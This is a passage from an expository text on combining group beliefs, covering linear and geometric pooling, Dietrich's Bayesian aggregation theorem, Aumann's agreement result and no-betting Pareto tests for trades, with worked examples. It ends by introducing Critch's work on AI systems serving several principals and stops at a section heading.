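A forecaster predicts dry weather before 80 per cent of dry summers and before 20 per cent of wet ones, and Ada and Ben both accept these figures. This year the forecaster predicts a dry summer. That prediction is four times as likely before a dry summer as before a wet one, so under Bayes' rule each multiplies their odds on a dry summer by four. Ada's odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1, a probability of about 0.94. Ben's odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 0.5.

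| | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Geometric pooling | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, explain why the order makes no difference to geometric pooling. Evidence multiplies each person's probability for state $s$ by a number $L(s)$, which measures how likely the evidence is in that state. If the members update first, pooling gives, before rescaling,

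$[p_1(s)L(s)]^{v_1} \cdots [p_n(s)L(s)]^{v_n} = p_1(s)^{v_1} \cdots p_n(s)^{v_n}\,L(s)^{v_1 + \dots + v_n}.$

Because the weights add up to one, $L(s)$ enters exactly once, as it does when the group pools first.

With linear pooling, updating the group's average belief gives the same result as updating each person's belief and then reweighting by how likely each person thought the evidence was. Ada gave a dry prediction a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and Ben gave it 0.32. If the group uses these numbers as weights to average their updated beliefs, it gets 0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.80, the same as if it had pooled first. If everyone thought the evidence equally likely, the weights don't change, so the order of pooling and updating makes no difference. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* proposes a weaker requirement, that the two orders must agree only if the experts agreed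 on the probability of every state that the evidence rules out.

A group that averages its members' beliefs again after each piece of news can be certain to lose money. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, extend to groups a standard argument that a bookmaker can exploit anyone who does not update by Bayes' rule. Suppose a ticket pays 100 coins if the summer is dry. Before the forecast, the group agrees to buy the ticket from a bookmaker for 80 coins if the forecaster predicts a dry summer. It also accepts an even bet of 4 coins that the forecaster will predict a dry summer, because on average its members think the two possible predictions equally likely. If the forecaster does predict a dry summer, Ada and Ben update, average their new beliefs and sell the ticket back for 72 coins. The group then loses 8 coins on the ticket and wins 4 on the bet, a net loss of 4. If the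 forecaster makes the other prediction, the group buys no ticket and loses 4 coins on the bet.

The order also gives power to anyone who controls the evidence. Dietrich and List point out that such a person could release it before or after the members pool their beliefs, depending on which leads to the group belief that person wants.

The group could avoid both problems by averaging its members' beliefs once and then updating the result without consulting them again. This is a reasonable policy, but the group's belief then depends on when it averaged. Two farms with identical members and identical evidence could assign probabilities of 0.80 and 0.72 to a dry summer because one met a day earlier.

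### A theorem for groups that update

In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) shows how the order can change a decision. In his version of the duel, Hugo has a utility of 1 for winning and −5 for dying, as before, but Felix doesn't mind dying, so his utilities are 1 and 0. The group's average utility is 0.5 if Hugo wins and −2 if Felix does. There are three states: Hugo is stronger, Felix is stronger, or Felix has a better weapon and will win. Hugo gives these states probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, and Felix gives them 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70.

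Both men then learn that Felix has no better weapon. If the group averaged their beliefs before this news and then updates the average, it gives Hugo a 0.83 chance of winning, values the duel at about 0.08 and approves it. If each man updates first and the group then averages their beliefs, it gives Hugo a 0.72 chance, values the duel at −0.19 and refuses it. With geometric pooling, the group values the duel at about 0.01 in either order.

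Dietrich's theorem covers rules that give a group preference for every combination of beliefs the members might hold, as long as there is some state that nobody rules out. The members and the group all maximise subjective expected utility. For members with given utilities, he assumes that:

1. when everyone learns that an event has happened, the group's new preference is its old one updated by Bayes' rule;
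2. if all members hold the same belief about *every* event, and all are indifferent between two acts, the group is indifferent too;
3. the group preference never jumps in response to tiny changes in the members' preferences.

A rule satisfies these conditions if and only if the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and the group's belief comes from geometric pooling with fixed weights.

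The second condition, which Dietrich calls *minimal Pareto*, is weaker than the restricted Pareto condition that leads to linear pooling. It applies only when members have no factual disagreement; agreeing on the outcome probabilities of the two acts is not enough. Like Harsanyi's Pareto indifference, it allows negative utility weights unless one strengthens it.

The proof shows where the multiplication comes from. Suppose everyone learns that either state $s$ or state $t$ is true. Updating doesn't change the ratio of the two states' probabilities for any member or for the group. So the group's ratio can depend only on the members' ratios, and Dietrich shows that it is the same function $f$ of them for every pair of states. With a third state $u$, the ratio of $s$ to $u$ is the ratio of $s$ to $t$ times the ratio of $t$ to $u$. This holds for each member and for the group, so applying $f$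 to products of the members' ratios must give the product of the group's ratios. The only continuous functions that do this raise each member's ratio to a power and multiply the results. The exponents are the members' weights, and they add up to one because the group adopts any belief that all members share.

The theorem fails when there are only two states, because everybody who learns that one is ruled out then knows the other is true, so linear pooling also passes the test. To apply the theorem to the forecast, one has to include the forecaster's prediction in the description of each state, which makes four states.

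### What geometric pooling gives up

Under geometric pooling, if any member with a positive weight gives a state a probability of zero, so does the group, and no later evidence can raise it. Very small probabilities have nearly the same effect. If Ada gives an event a probability of 0.5, Ben gives it one in a million, and they have equal weights, linear pooling gives about 0.25, while geometric pooling gives about 0.001. A member who is stubborn, or who exaggerates to get their way, therefore has close to a veto.

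Geometric pooling can also fail to give an answer. In an example from *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, Alice gives three states probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, while Bob gives them 0, 0 and 1. Either Alice or Bob gives each state a probability of zero, so every product is zero. Dietrich excludes such cases because one of the states is presumably true, and no rational person could have conclusive evidence against the truth.

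When the zeros come from good evidence, the group needs a veto. In the search for the donkey, linear pooling gave the village a probability of 1/4, but geometric pooling correctly gives the village a probability of 1 and each field a probability of zero.

The other cost is that the group can abandon probabilities on which everyone agrees. Suppose there are four states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | States 1 and 2 together |
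|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Linear pooling | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Geometric pooling | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Ada and Ben are both indifferent between winning a prize in the first two states and winning it on the toss of a fair coin. The group prefers the coin, which violates the restricted Pareto condition.

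Dietrich's defence is that people can agree on a probability for conflicting reasons. He imagines people who all believe that Brexit harms the British economy. Some believe it because they think the government's advisers said so and were telling the truth, and others because they think the advisers denied it and were mistaken. The four-state example fits this defence if Ada has strong evidence against state 2 and Ben has strong evidence against state 1. Their combined evidence then counts against both states, so 0.22 is closer to the truth than 0.50. If they both started with a probability of 0.25 for every state and learned unrelated things, the right answer would be about 0.07. But if the numbers are only hunches, the group has no hidden evidence to recover, and it is hard to see why it should reject a probability that Ada and Ben both accept.

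With geometric pooling, the result also depends on how finely the group describes the states. If the group treats states 1 and 2 as a single state, Ada and Ben hold identical beliefs, and geometric pooling gives that state 0.50. Linear pooling gives 0.50 under either description. It makes the group's probability for an event depend only on the members' probabilities for that event, so nobody can change it by dividing the states more finely. János Aczél and Carl Wagner, and independently Kevin McConway, proved in the early 1980s that with three or more states, linear pooling is the only method that has this property and preserves unanimous beliefs.

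Dietrich replies that people often revise their own probabilities when someone describes the possibilities in more detail, so linear pooling isn't stable in practice either. This is a fair point about real committees, but Ada's and Ben's probabilities stay the same here, and the group's probability still moves from 0.22 to 0.50.

Dietrich conjectures that a group cannot have the advantages of both methods. A rule that satisfied both the restricted Pareto condition and his own conditions would have to pool linearly and geometrically at once, which is possible only if one member has all the belief weight.

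### Weighting members by track record

Neither method specifies the belief weights. An obvious basis for them is each person's forecasting record. Dietrich and List warn that linear pooling requires each person's weight to be the same for every event, because weights that vary can produce probabilities that don't sum to 1. The group therefore can't follow Ada on the weather and Ben on crop prices. To see the problem, suppose a summer can be dry, mild or wet. If the group takes its 0.5 for a dry summer from Ada and its 0.6 for a wet one from Ben, those two probabilities already sum to 1.1.

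Updating the weights as people's track records change causes a different problem. After the forecaster's prediction, the group might reasonably give Ada more weight, since she thought that prediction more likely than Ben did. Under linear pooling, updating the group's average does this automatically, raising her weight from 0.50 to 0.68. Under geometric pooling, the weights stay fixed. If the group raised Ada's weight to 0.68 anyway, it would give a dry summer a probability of about 0.87 instead of 0.80. This would violate Bayes' rule, and the group chose geometric pooling in order to follow that rule.

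Dietrich notes that linear pooling still violates Bayes' rule when the weights depend on people's current beliefs, unless one person has all the weight. Current beliefs do not show who predicted the evidence. Someone who now assigns a probability of 0.94 may have expected the evidence or been surprised by it, so the group has to keep a record of past forecasts.

### Reports that hide what people know

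So far the evidence has mostly been public. Private evidence can mislead a group that pools its members' beliefs, as in the search for the donkey. Mongin's urn example shows how an observer can sometimes recover private evidence from what people report.

Suppose 10 per cent of the balls in the urn are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer who sees neither ball asks each person how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even (zero or two). Someone who has drawn a black ball thinks the other person probably drew black too, and answers 0.9. Someone who has drawn a white ball thinks it is probably the only white one drawn, and answers 0.1.

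Both people answer 0.1, which is right given what each has seen. Pooling the two answers, linearly or geometrically, also gives 0.1. But only someone who had drawn a white ball would give that answer, so the observer should conclude that both balls were white and that the number is certainly even. Mongin takes this as a reason to question linear pooling, which always preserves such agreements.

Geometric pooling would have worked if the observer had asked for a probability for each combination of balls. Each person rules out every combination in which their own ball is black, which leaves only two white balls. Geometric pooling works whenever people start from the same belief and their evidence only rules out states. If $p$ is the shared starting belief, each person's updated probability for any state $s$ they haven't ruled out is $p(s)$ times a constant specific to that person. Geometric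 pooling therefore gives probabilities proportional to $p(s)$ on the states that nobody has ruled out, which is what people would believe if they had shared their evidence. *Support for Geometric Pooling* connects this with the principle that beliefs should rest on one's total evidence, and finds that geometric pooling still has an advantage over linear pooling when people start from different beliefs.

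People rarely report a probability for every detailed state. Suppose Ada and Ben both start with a probability of 0.5 for a dry summer, and only Ada hears the forecast. She moves to 0.8 and he stays at 0.5. Pooling these two numbers geometrically gives odds of √(4 × 1) = 2 to 1, or a probability of about 0.67. If Ada had told Ben about the forecast, both would have been at 0.8.

Suppose two people both start with a probability of 0.5 and, after seeing evidence, both report 0.9. If they heard the same forecast, the group's probability should also be 0.9. If they relied on independent evidence, each piece multiplies the odds by nine, so the group's odds should be 81 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.99. The reports are identical in the two cases, so no formula that uses only the reports can be right in both.

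For independent private evidence and a shared starting belief $p$, Dietrich and List recommend *multiplicative pooling*:

$p_0(s) = c\,\dfrac{p_1(s) \times \dots \times p_n(s)}{p(s)^{n-1}}.$

Dividing by $p(s)^{n-1}$ makes the starting belief count once instead of $n$ times. If people's evidence partly overlaps, this formula counts the overlap more than once, and the group needs a more complicated method. In the most general approach, the group treats the reports themselves as evidence and estimates how likely each report would be in each state, as the observer of the urn does. Dietrich and List find this very natural in principle but doubt that a real group could agree on such a detailed model of its members.

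As with the donkey, a simpler remedy is for people to talk. If the two people at the urn hear each other's answers, each can infer that the other drew a white ball, and both change their answer to 1. Mongin conjectures that no fixed number of these exchanges is always enough to prevent unanimity from misleading the observer.

### When people cannot agree to disagree

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal, even if the two have seen very different evidence. A *prior* is a person's belief before receiving their private evidence. Something is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end.

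The proof starts with the smallest event that is common knowledge between Ada and Ben. This event divides into cases that differ in what Ada has learned. Her probability for the event they are assessing must be the same in every case, or it wouldn't be common knowledge. That number is therefore also her probability given only the common knowledge. The same reasoning applies to Ben. Since they have the same prior and the same common knowledge, their probabilities are equal.

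Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. In Aumann's example, there are four equally likely states. Ada learns whether the true state is one of the first two, and Ben learns only whether it is state 4. They each estimate the probability that the state is 1 or 4. If the true state is 1, Ada's answer is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's answer in advance. But Ben can't be sure that Ada knows his answer, because he can't rule out state 3, where she wouldn't know it. They come to agree if they say their answers aloud. When Ben says 1/3, everyone can tell that the state isn't 4. If Ada still says 1/2 after hearing this, the state can't be 3, because she would then say 0. Ben now knows that the state is 1 or 2, so he changes his answer to 1/2.

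People can agree on a probability without having shared their evidence. Suppose Ada and Ben each toss a fair coin in private and want to know whether the coins match. Whatever they see, each puts the probability of a match at 1/2. They learn nothing by telling each other this number, but they could settle the question by showing each other their coins. A group should therefore ask people for their evidence where it can, and not only for their conclusions.

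### Where the disagreement comes from

Whether full discussion would end all disagreement depends on whether people have the same prior. Harsanyi argued in 1968 that they should, on the grounds that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. If he was right, and Ada and Ben were fully rational and shared all their evidence, they would come to hold the same belief. Harsanyi's theorem, which requires shared beliefs, would then apply to them again.

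Savage's axioms don't support this view. They require each person's beliefs to be coherent but don't determine what those beliefs are, so Ada and Ben could start at 0.8 and 0.2 without violating the axioms. Aumann also acknowledged that people who respect each other's opinions often continue to disagree, which might count as evidence against Harsanyi. He didn't think it conclusive, because each person may suspect the other of a systematic bias, such as ignoring unpleasant information. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted by the economics website Econlib (2015), argue that another person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows. That is a good reason to take a neighbour's forecast seriously, but it cannot remove a difference that doesn't come from information.

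So disagreement can survive a full discussion if people have different priors, or if they doubt each other's honesty or reasoning. Evidence can make a difference in priors less important without removing it. Ada's odds on a dry summer start at 16 times Ben's, and they stay at 16 times his after any evidence that both interpret the same way. After three independent predictions as reliable as the forecaster's, her probability is about 0.996 and his is 0.94. For most decisions this difference hardly matters. But if little evidence will ever arrive, as with the effects of a new bridge over several generations, the original disagreement remains almost unchanged.

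Aumann thought that reconciling people's probabilities makes sense when they are implicitly exchanging information, but not when their priors differ "innately". A group can pool information because each piece of evidence bears on the same facts for everyone. When priors differ, the group can only compromise between them, and the belief weights then represent how much influence each person should have, or how far the group trusts their judgement.

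Dietrich and List show how to treat the two kinds of disagreement separately. The group first pools the members' priors geometrically, then multiplies in each person's private evidence at full strength. Suppose Ada's prior odds on a dry summer are 4 to 1 and Ben's are 1 to 4. Ada then finds evidence that doubles her odds to 8 to 1, and Ben finds independent evidence that quadruples his to 1 to 1. Pooling the priors gives even odds, and the two pieces of evidence raise these to 8 to 1, a probability of about 0.89. If the group instead pools only Ada's and Ben's final probabilities, it gets about 0.74 with geometric pooling and 0.69 with linear pooling, because both methods give less than full weight to evidence that neither person disputes. However, the better method requires the group to know what its members believed before they saw their evidence, which many people could not tell it.

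## Separating bets from useful exchange

A group that plants a field together needs some belief about the weather, but many choices affect only people who have already agreed to trade with one another. Judging such a trade often requires no forecast, only a way to tell whether the agreement is a good reason to approve it. Under the ex ante Pareto principle, every agreement is a good reason. The restricted Pareto condition covers only trades whose odds nobody disputes. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposes a test between these two.

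### Fruit, oil and a start-up

Suppose Ada and Ben each have an apple and a banana. Ada values an apple twice as much as a banana, and Ben values a banana twice as much as an apple. If Ada trades her banana for Ben's apple, both gain.

Now suppose they have a dollar each. Ada thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year's time, and Ben thinks the chance is 1/3. They agree that Ada gets both dollars if oil costs more than $100 and Ben gets both if it doesn't. Let $x_1$ stand for apples, or for dollars when oil is expensive, and $x_2$ for bananas, or for dollars when oil is cheap. With a suitable scale for the fruit, the same formulas describe both cases:

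$U_A = \tfrac23x_1 + \tfrac13x_2, \qquad U_B = \tfrac13x_1 + \tfrac23x_2.$

Each person starts at 1 and ends at 4/3, so the Pareto principle favours both trades. But only the oil bet requires someone to be wrong, because the chance of expensive oil can't be both 2/3 and 1/3. Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues make the same contrast in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (2013), using a ring that sells for $100. The sale is unobjectionable if the buyer finds the ring beautiful. It is much more objectionable if he thinks the ring will let him foresee the future and the seller thinks it won't.

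Approving trades only between people who hold the same beliefs would block some useful ones. Agnes has $1 million and an idea for a company that will be worth $10 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. She puts the chance of success at 0.9 but won't risk all her money. Barry, who runs a venture capital fund and doesn't mind risk, puts it at 0.3. He offers to invest the $1 million in return for half the profit. If the company succeeds, each of them gains $4.5 million. If it fails, Barry loses $1 million and Agnes loses nothing. Barry expects to gain 0.3 × 4.5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.65 million, so they sign the deal.

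Agnes and Barry disagree more than Ada and Ben do about oil, but their deal doesn't depend on the disagreement. Both would still want it if Barry became as confident as Agnes, or if she became as doubtful as he is.

### A belief that everyone could share

Consider a change from act $g$ to act $f$. A person is affected if the two acts differ in utility for them in at least one state. Then $f$ *no-betting Pareto dominates* $g$ if at least one person is affected and:

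1. every affected person prefers $f$ to $g$, judging by their own beliefs;
2. there is a single belief $p^*$ such that, for every affected person $i$, $\sum_s p^*(s)\,u_i(f(s)) > \sum_s p^*(s)\,u_i(g(s)).$

The second condition requires that everyone would still want the change if they all held the belief $p^*$, even if nobody actually holds it. The table applies this condition to the three trades and to two examples from the debate about spurious unanimity, where $q$ is the shared probability of the event in brackets.

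| Change | Who would gain | Supporting beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit swap | Ada and Ben, at any $q$ | all |
| Oil bet (oil is expensive) | Ada if 2$q$ > 1, Ben if 2(1 − $q$) > 1 | none |
| Start-up (it succeeds) | Agnes if 4.5$q$ > 0, Barry if 4.5$q$ − (1 − $q$) > 0 | $q$ above 0.18 |
| Duel (Hugo wins) | Hugo if $q$ > 5/6, Felix if $q$ < 1/6 | none |
| Project that gives one person 20 and the other −10 (the first person gains) | the first if $q$ > 1/3, the second if $q$ < 2/3 | $q$ between 1/3 and 2/3 |

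The project passes the no-betting test, although Mongin and Pivato doubted that the Pareto principle should apply to the project. If both people thought the odds were even, each would expect to gain 5, so they could agree without contradicting each other. The test excludes only agreements that no shared belief could produce, so it excludes less than Mongin's argument from reasons would.

### What the test excludes

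Gilboa and colleagues prove that a supporting belief exists exactly when every way of weighting the affected people passes a check. For any weights $\lambda_i$ that are zero or more and add up to one, there must be a state $s$ in which

$\sum_i \lambda_i u_i(f(s)) > \sum_i \lambda_i u_i(g(s)).$

So a change fails if there is even one set of weights under which Harsanyi's sum rises in no state. The oil bet fails at equal weights, because Ada and Ben have two dollars between them whatever happens to the price. The start-up passes at all weights, because success gives both partners $4.5 million.

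The proof turns the question into a game in which one player picks a state, the other picks an affected person, and the first player receives whatever that person gains from the change in that state. If the players choose at random, the first player's probabilities over states are a belief, and the second player's probabilities over people are a set of weights. A supporting belief is a strategy that gives the first player a positive average payoff whichever person the second player picks. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, such a strategy exists exactly when the first player can get a positive average payoff against any set of weights known in advance. Against known weights, the first player only needs to pick the best state.

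A pure bet can never benefit everyone involved under a single shared belief. For trades in money, Gilboa and colleagues define a bet as a change that everyone affected wants, that adds no money in any state, and that starts from a position in which nobody's wealth depends on the state. Nobody in their model likes risk for its own sake, so everyone could benefit under a shared belief only if the bet raised each person's expected wealth. Total expected wealth would then rise too, which is impossible because a bet only transfers money between people.

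Trades that reduce risk can pass the test of appealing to both people under some shared belief. Suppose Ada's field yields 20 sacks of grain in a dry summer and 80 in a wet one, while Ben's yields 80 in a dry summer and 20 in a wet one. If they split the combined harvest equally, each gets 50 sacks whatever the weather. Ada gives a dry summer a probability of 0.8 and Ben gives it 0.2, so each expects their own field to do badly. If utility is the logarithm of a person's grain, each field is worth only about 26 guaranteed sacks to its owner, and both want to split. If both instead gave a dry summer a probability of 0.5, each field would be worth 40 guaranteed sacks to its owner, which is still less than 50, so both would still want to split.

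If they started with 50 sacks each and agreed, as in Starr's grain market, that Ada would have 80 in a dry summer and 20 in a wet one, the trade would fail the test. But once they had signed those contracts, cancelling them would also fail, because both would rather keep them. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on where people start.

Another of their theorems concerns what a bookmaker who doesn't know anyone's beliefs can learn from an agreement. If Ada and Ben accept the oil bet, the bookmaker can infer that she puts the chance of expensive oil above one half and he puts it below. The bookmaker can then offer them another small bet and take a fee from each. The bookmaker can infer from the start-up deal only that Agnes gives success some chance and Barry gives it more than 0.18. They might hold the same belief, so the bookmaker has learned nothing to exploit.

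Gilboa and colleagues consider trades in money that everyone affected wants. They prove that a trade makes such a bet possible exactly when it has no supporting belief. The bookmaker can design the bet without knowing who disagrees with whom, and at least two people will accept it from any riskless starting position. Only the size of the stakes may have to depend on people's beliefs.

### Tests that use people's actual beliefs

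A bet can fail the no-betting test, but the test can't rank it below doing nothing, because the people who made the bet prefer it. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, propose a test that can rank it lower. In their story, two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, bet $100 on whether a pillow had a natural filling. Joe put the chance at 0.9 and Bob at 0.1. They would have to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner would replace it for $50. Each expected to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = $35, although together they were certain to lose $50.

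The *belief-neutral criterion* is for someone who knows that some of the members' beliefs are distorted but not whose. That person calculates everyone's expected utility under the same belief, and repeats this for every weighted average of the members' beliefs. One option is better than another if its sum of expected utilities is never lower and is higher at least once. The pillow bet loses $50 under every belief, so it is worse than no bet. Expected utility is linear in probabilities, so it is enough to check each member's own belief. When the criterion ranks one option above another, linear pooling with the same utility weights agrees, whatever non-negative belief weights are used.

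This version requires someone to decide how much each person counts. Under Joe's belief, he gains $35 from the bet and Bob loses $85, so anyone who counted Joe more than about 2.4 times as heavily as Bob would favour the bet. Brunnermeier and colleagues therefore add a version without weights. Under Joe's belief, both men would do better if Bob gave Joe $80 instead of betting, because Joe would gain $80 rather than $35 and Bob would lose $80 rather than $85. Under any mixture of their beliefs, some gift is better than the bet for both men, so the bet is inefficient. The gift required varies with the belief, but leaving the pillow alone is efficient under every mixture.

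Gayer and colleagues propose *unanimity Pareto dominance*, which requires everyone to gain under every member's beliefs, including their own. They justify it as a standard of good faith. If Ann makes a trade that she expects her partner to lose from, she is taking advantage of what she considers his mistake. Billot and Qu later built their Pareto principle on the same comparison.

The start-up passes all three tests. In a variant by Gayer and colleagues, the entrepreneur has no money and must work sixteen hours a day for three years. Suppose this is true of Agnes, and that we count her gains in dollars as we did for Barry. The table shows the results if the work is as bad for her as losing $1.5 million or $3 million.

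| Cost of Agnes's work | Agnes's expected gain at 0.9 and at 0.3 ($ million) | Sum of both gains at 0.9 and at 0.3 ($ million) | No-betting | Unanimity | Belief-neutral, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.05 and 1.35 | 8 and 2 | passes | passes | better than no deal |
| $1.5 million | 2.55 and −0.15 | 6.5 and 0.5 | passes | fails | better than no deal |
| $3 million | 1.05 and −1.65 | 5 and −1 | passes | fails | unranked |

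The deal passes the no-betting test in every row because Agnes's own belief supports it. It fails the unanimity test once Barry thinks Agnes would be better off staying at home. In the middle row it still passes the belief-neutral test, because at 0.3 Barry's expected gain of $0.65 million outweighs Agnes's expected loss of $0.15 million. So a deal can pass the belief-neutral test even when one partner believes it will hurt the other.

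The unanimity test seems too strict because it can block ordinary insurance. When Ada and Ben consider splitting their harvests, Ben thinks a wet summer is likely. Under his belief, Ada's field is worth about 61 guaranteed sacks, so he thinks she loses by accepting 50. She thinks the same about him. The trade therefore fails the unanimity test, even though it protects both of them from a bad harvest. It passes the belief-neutral test with equal weights because the sum of their logarithmic utilities rises in either kind of summer.

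### Which beliefs can support a trade

The supporting belief in the no-betting test need not be a mixture of the members' beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues argue that when people disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, and so all of them might be wrong.

Their own example shows how much this test allows. Abigail and Bart each have 2 units of income and can exchange them for a joint investment. It pays Abigail 3 and Bart 0 in the first state, Abigail 0 and Bart 3 in the second, and each of them 4 in the third. Abigail is certain of the first state and Bart is certain of the second, so both rule out the third. Under any shared belief that rules out the third state, they could not both expect to gain. But if they both gave each state a probability of one third, each would expect 7/3, which is more than 2, so the investment passes the test.

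This creates a loophole. If everyone wants a trade but no shared belief supports it, we can add a state in which the trade brings everyone eternal bliss. A belief that gives this state enough probability then supports the trade, even if all the traders consider the state impossible. Gilboa and colleagues concede that one must choose the states with care. The belief-neutral and unanimity tests avoid the problem because they use only the traders' own beliefs and mixtures of them. Gilboa and colleagues are right that everyone can be wrong, but this justifies small departures from people's beliefs much better than it justifies counting a state that nobody takes seriously.

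The test can also be too narrow. *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* (Gilboa and Samuelson, 2022) extends it to people who judge an act by its lowest expected utility under a set of beliefs. With a shared set of beliefs, people may all accept a trade that they would not all accept under any single shared probability. Suppose Ada's field is worth 10 to her in a wet summer and 0 in a dry one, Ben's is worth 0 to him in a wet summer and 10 in a dry one, and an insurer offers each of them a guaranteed 4 in exchange for the harvest. With a single shared probability $q$ for a dry summer, Ada would accept only if $q$ were above 0.6, and Ben only if it were below 0.4. But if both considered every probability from 0.2 to 0.8, each would value their own field at 2 and accept.

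The extension still rules out pure bets. *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* proves that the new test and the original agree whenever people start from a riskless position. Someone who gives up a guaranteed amount must expect at least as much in return under every belief in the set, so any one of those beliefs would also support the trade.

### Agreeing on a voting rule

People can also bet against each other when they choose how to make decisions. In *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025) describe two camps, one that wants an amendment to pass and one that wants it to fail. Each believes that more than two thirds of voters are on its side, so both would support a two-thirds rule because they expect to win under it. They couldn't both expect to win if they agreed about the size of the camps.

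Nakada and colleagues judge a rule by its *responsiveness* for each voter, the probability that the decision matches what that voter wants. If this is one half or less for everyone, a rule that always made the opposite decision would be at least as good for everyone. They call a rule *robust* for a set of beliefs about how people will vote if, under every belief in the set, at least one voter's responsiveness is above one half. When the set contains all mixtures of the voters' own beliefs, robustness is the same as belief-neutral efficiency in a choice between the rule and its opposite.

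They prove that a rule is robust exactly when some fixed, nonnegative weights make the weighted average of voters' responsiveness exceed one half under every belief in the set. If the set includes all possible beliefs, only weighted majority rules that never produce a tie are robust. If the rule must also treat all voters alike, the only robust rule is simple majority with an odd number of voters.

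The two-thirds rule isn't robust in this strong sense. With nine voters, an amendment that five support and four oppose fails, so only four people get what they want. If every vote split this way and every voter were equally likely to be among the four, everyone's responsiveness would be 4/9. The rule can still be robust for a narrower set of beliefs under which such votes are rare.

Nakada and colleagues also consider letting each voter judge the rule by their own belief, whatever it is. In that case only a dictatorship is robust, because anyone who isn't a dictator loses in at least one possible vote and could be certain that this vote will occur.

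### Objections from market regulation

The three tests for trades came out of a debate about financial markets, where much trade rests on disagreement. One objection to them is that speculation produces information. Brunnermeier and colleagues explain that traders who start from the same beliefs gather too little information, because each can learn part of what the others know just by looking at prices. Traders who disagree have an extra reason to investigate, and what they discover can help other people insure themselves.

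The no-betting test handles this badly if a regulator uses it to decide which trades to allow, because the oil bet fails however much outsiders learn from it. Ada and Ben still can't both gain under a shared belief. The belief-neutral test can include the outsiders' gains, but people may disagree about how large those are. Suppose removing a poisonous pillow from use had a net benefit of $100, and Bob thought there was a 0.9 chance that the pillow contained poison. The bet would then be worth 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −$35 in total under Joe's belief and 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = $85 under Bob's, so the test would leave it unranked. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise against intervening in such cases.

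The unanimity and belief-neutral tests are hard to apply because regulators rarely know what traders believe, and traders might misreport their beliefs to get a deal through. The no-betting test avoids this problem. The traders' willingness to trade shows that its first condition is met, and its second condition depends only on their utilities. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a regulator who asks the parties to a large financial deal for a list of possible states, what each party would gain or lose in each, and one belief under which no party would expect to lose. The regulator would specify the utility functions in advance, making a pension fund's more risk-averse than a hedge fund's. Gayer and colleagues show that a computer can search efficiently for such a belief. But if the parties write the list of states themselves, they could add one that makes their bet pass.

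Traders might also split a bet into steps that each pass on their own. In an example from Gayer and colleagues, one person is certain of state 1 and the other of state 2. Call them Ada and Ben, and let both start at 0 in each state.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| After the first step | Ada 2, Ben −3 | Ada −1, Ben 2 |
| After the second step | Ada 4, Ben −4 | Ada −4, Ben 4 |

Ada and Ben both want each step. A probability for state 1 between 1/3 and 2/5 supports the first step, and one between 3/5 and 2/3 supports the second. But no belief supports the two steps combined, because Ada would need the probability to be above one half and Ben would need it to be below. Gayer and colleagues prove that traders can't build a bet from such steps if every step leaves the total amount of money in each state unchanged. A regulator could therefore prevent these bets by checking the totals at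 each step.

A more basic complaint is that a test that can only withhold approval leaves many options unranked. Gilboa and colleagues accept this because they want to depart from the Pareto principle only when the case against it is compelling. An incomplete ranking is reasonable for private trades, since people who fail to agree can keep what they have, but it is not enough for a country that has to decide whether to build nuclear power plants. For collective decisions of that kind, they recommend averaging beliefs and utilities separately.

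Finally, one can argue that adults who understand they are betting should be free to do so. Joe and Bob may also have enjoyed their bet enough to justify the cost of a pillow. Gilboa and colleagues don't share this view but recognise that others might. They think the argument doesn't apply to institutions that manage other people's money. If two pension funds bet against each other on the price of oil, the members of one fund will lose part of their retirement income because of a forecast they didn't make.

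## Policies that shift weight toward whoever predicted better

The no-betting test excludes agreements that people could reach only because their beliefs differ. Another approach accepts these agreements and lets the group settle the bets. It keeps the full ex ante Pareto principle but applies it to whole *policies*, which are rules that fix what a system does after each possible history of observations. It gives up Harsanyi's fixed weights, so people who predicted the observations well gain influence over what the system does next.

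Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, developed this idea for AI systems. He imagines two countries that could build one powerful system together or compete to build their own. Competing would leave each less time to make its system safe, so he wants to find shared policies that both would prefer to competing. The people or bodies a system acts for are its *principals*. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, also mention families that share household robots and teams that share office software. MIRI's *New paper* (2017), an announcement from the research institute where Critch worked, adds that AI developers disagree widely about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. A method that works only for people with the same beliefs would not help them much.

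### Betting on the colour of a cake

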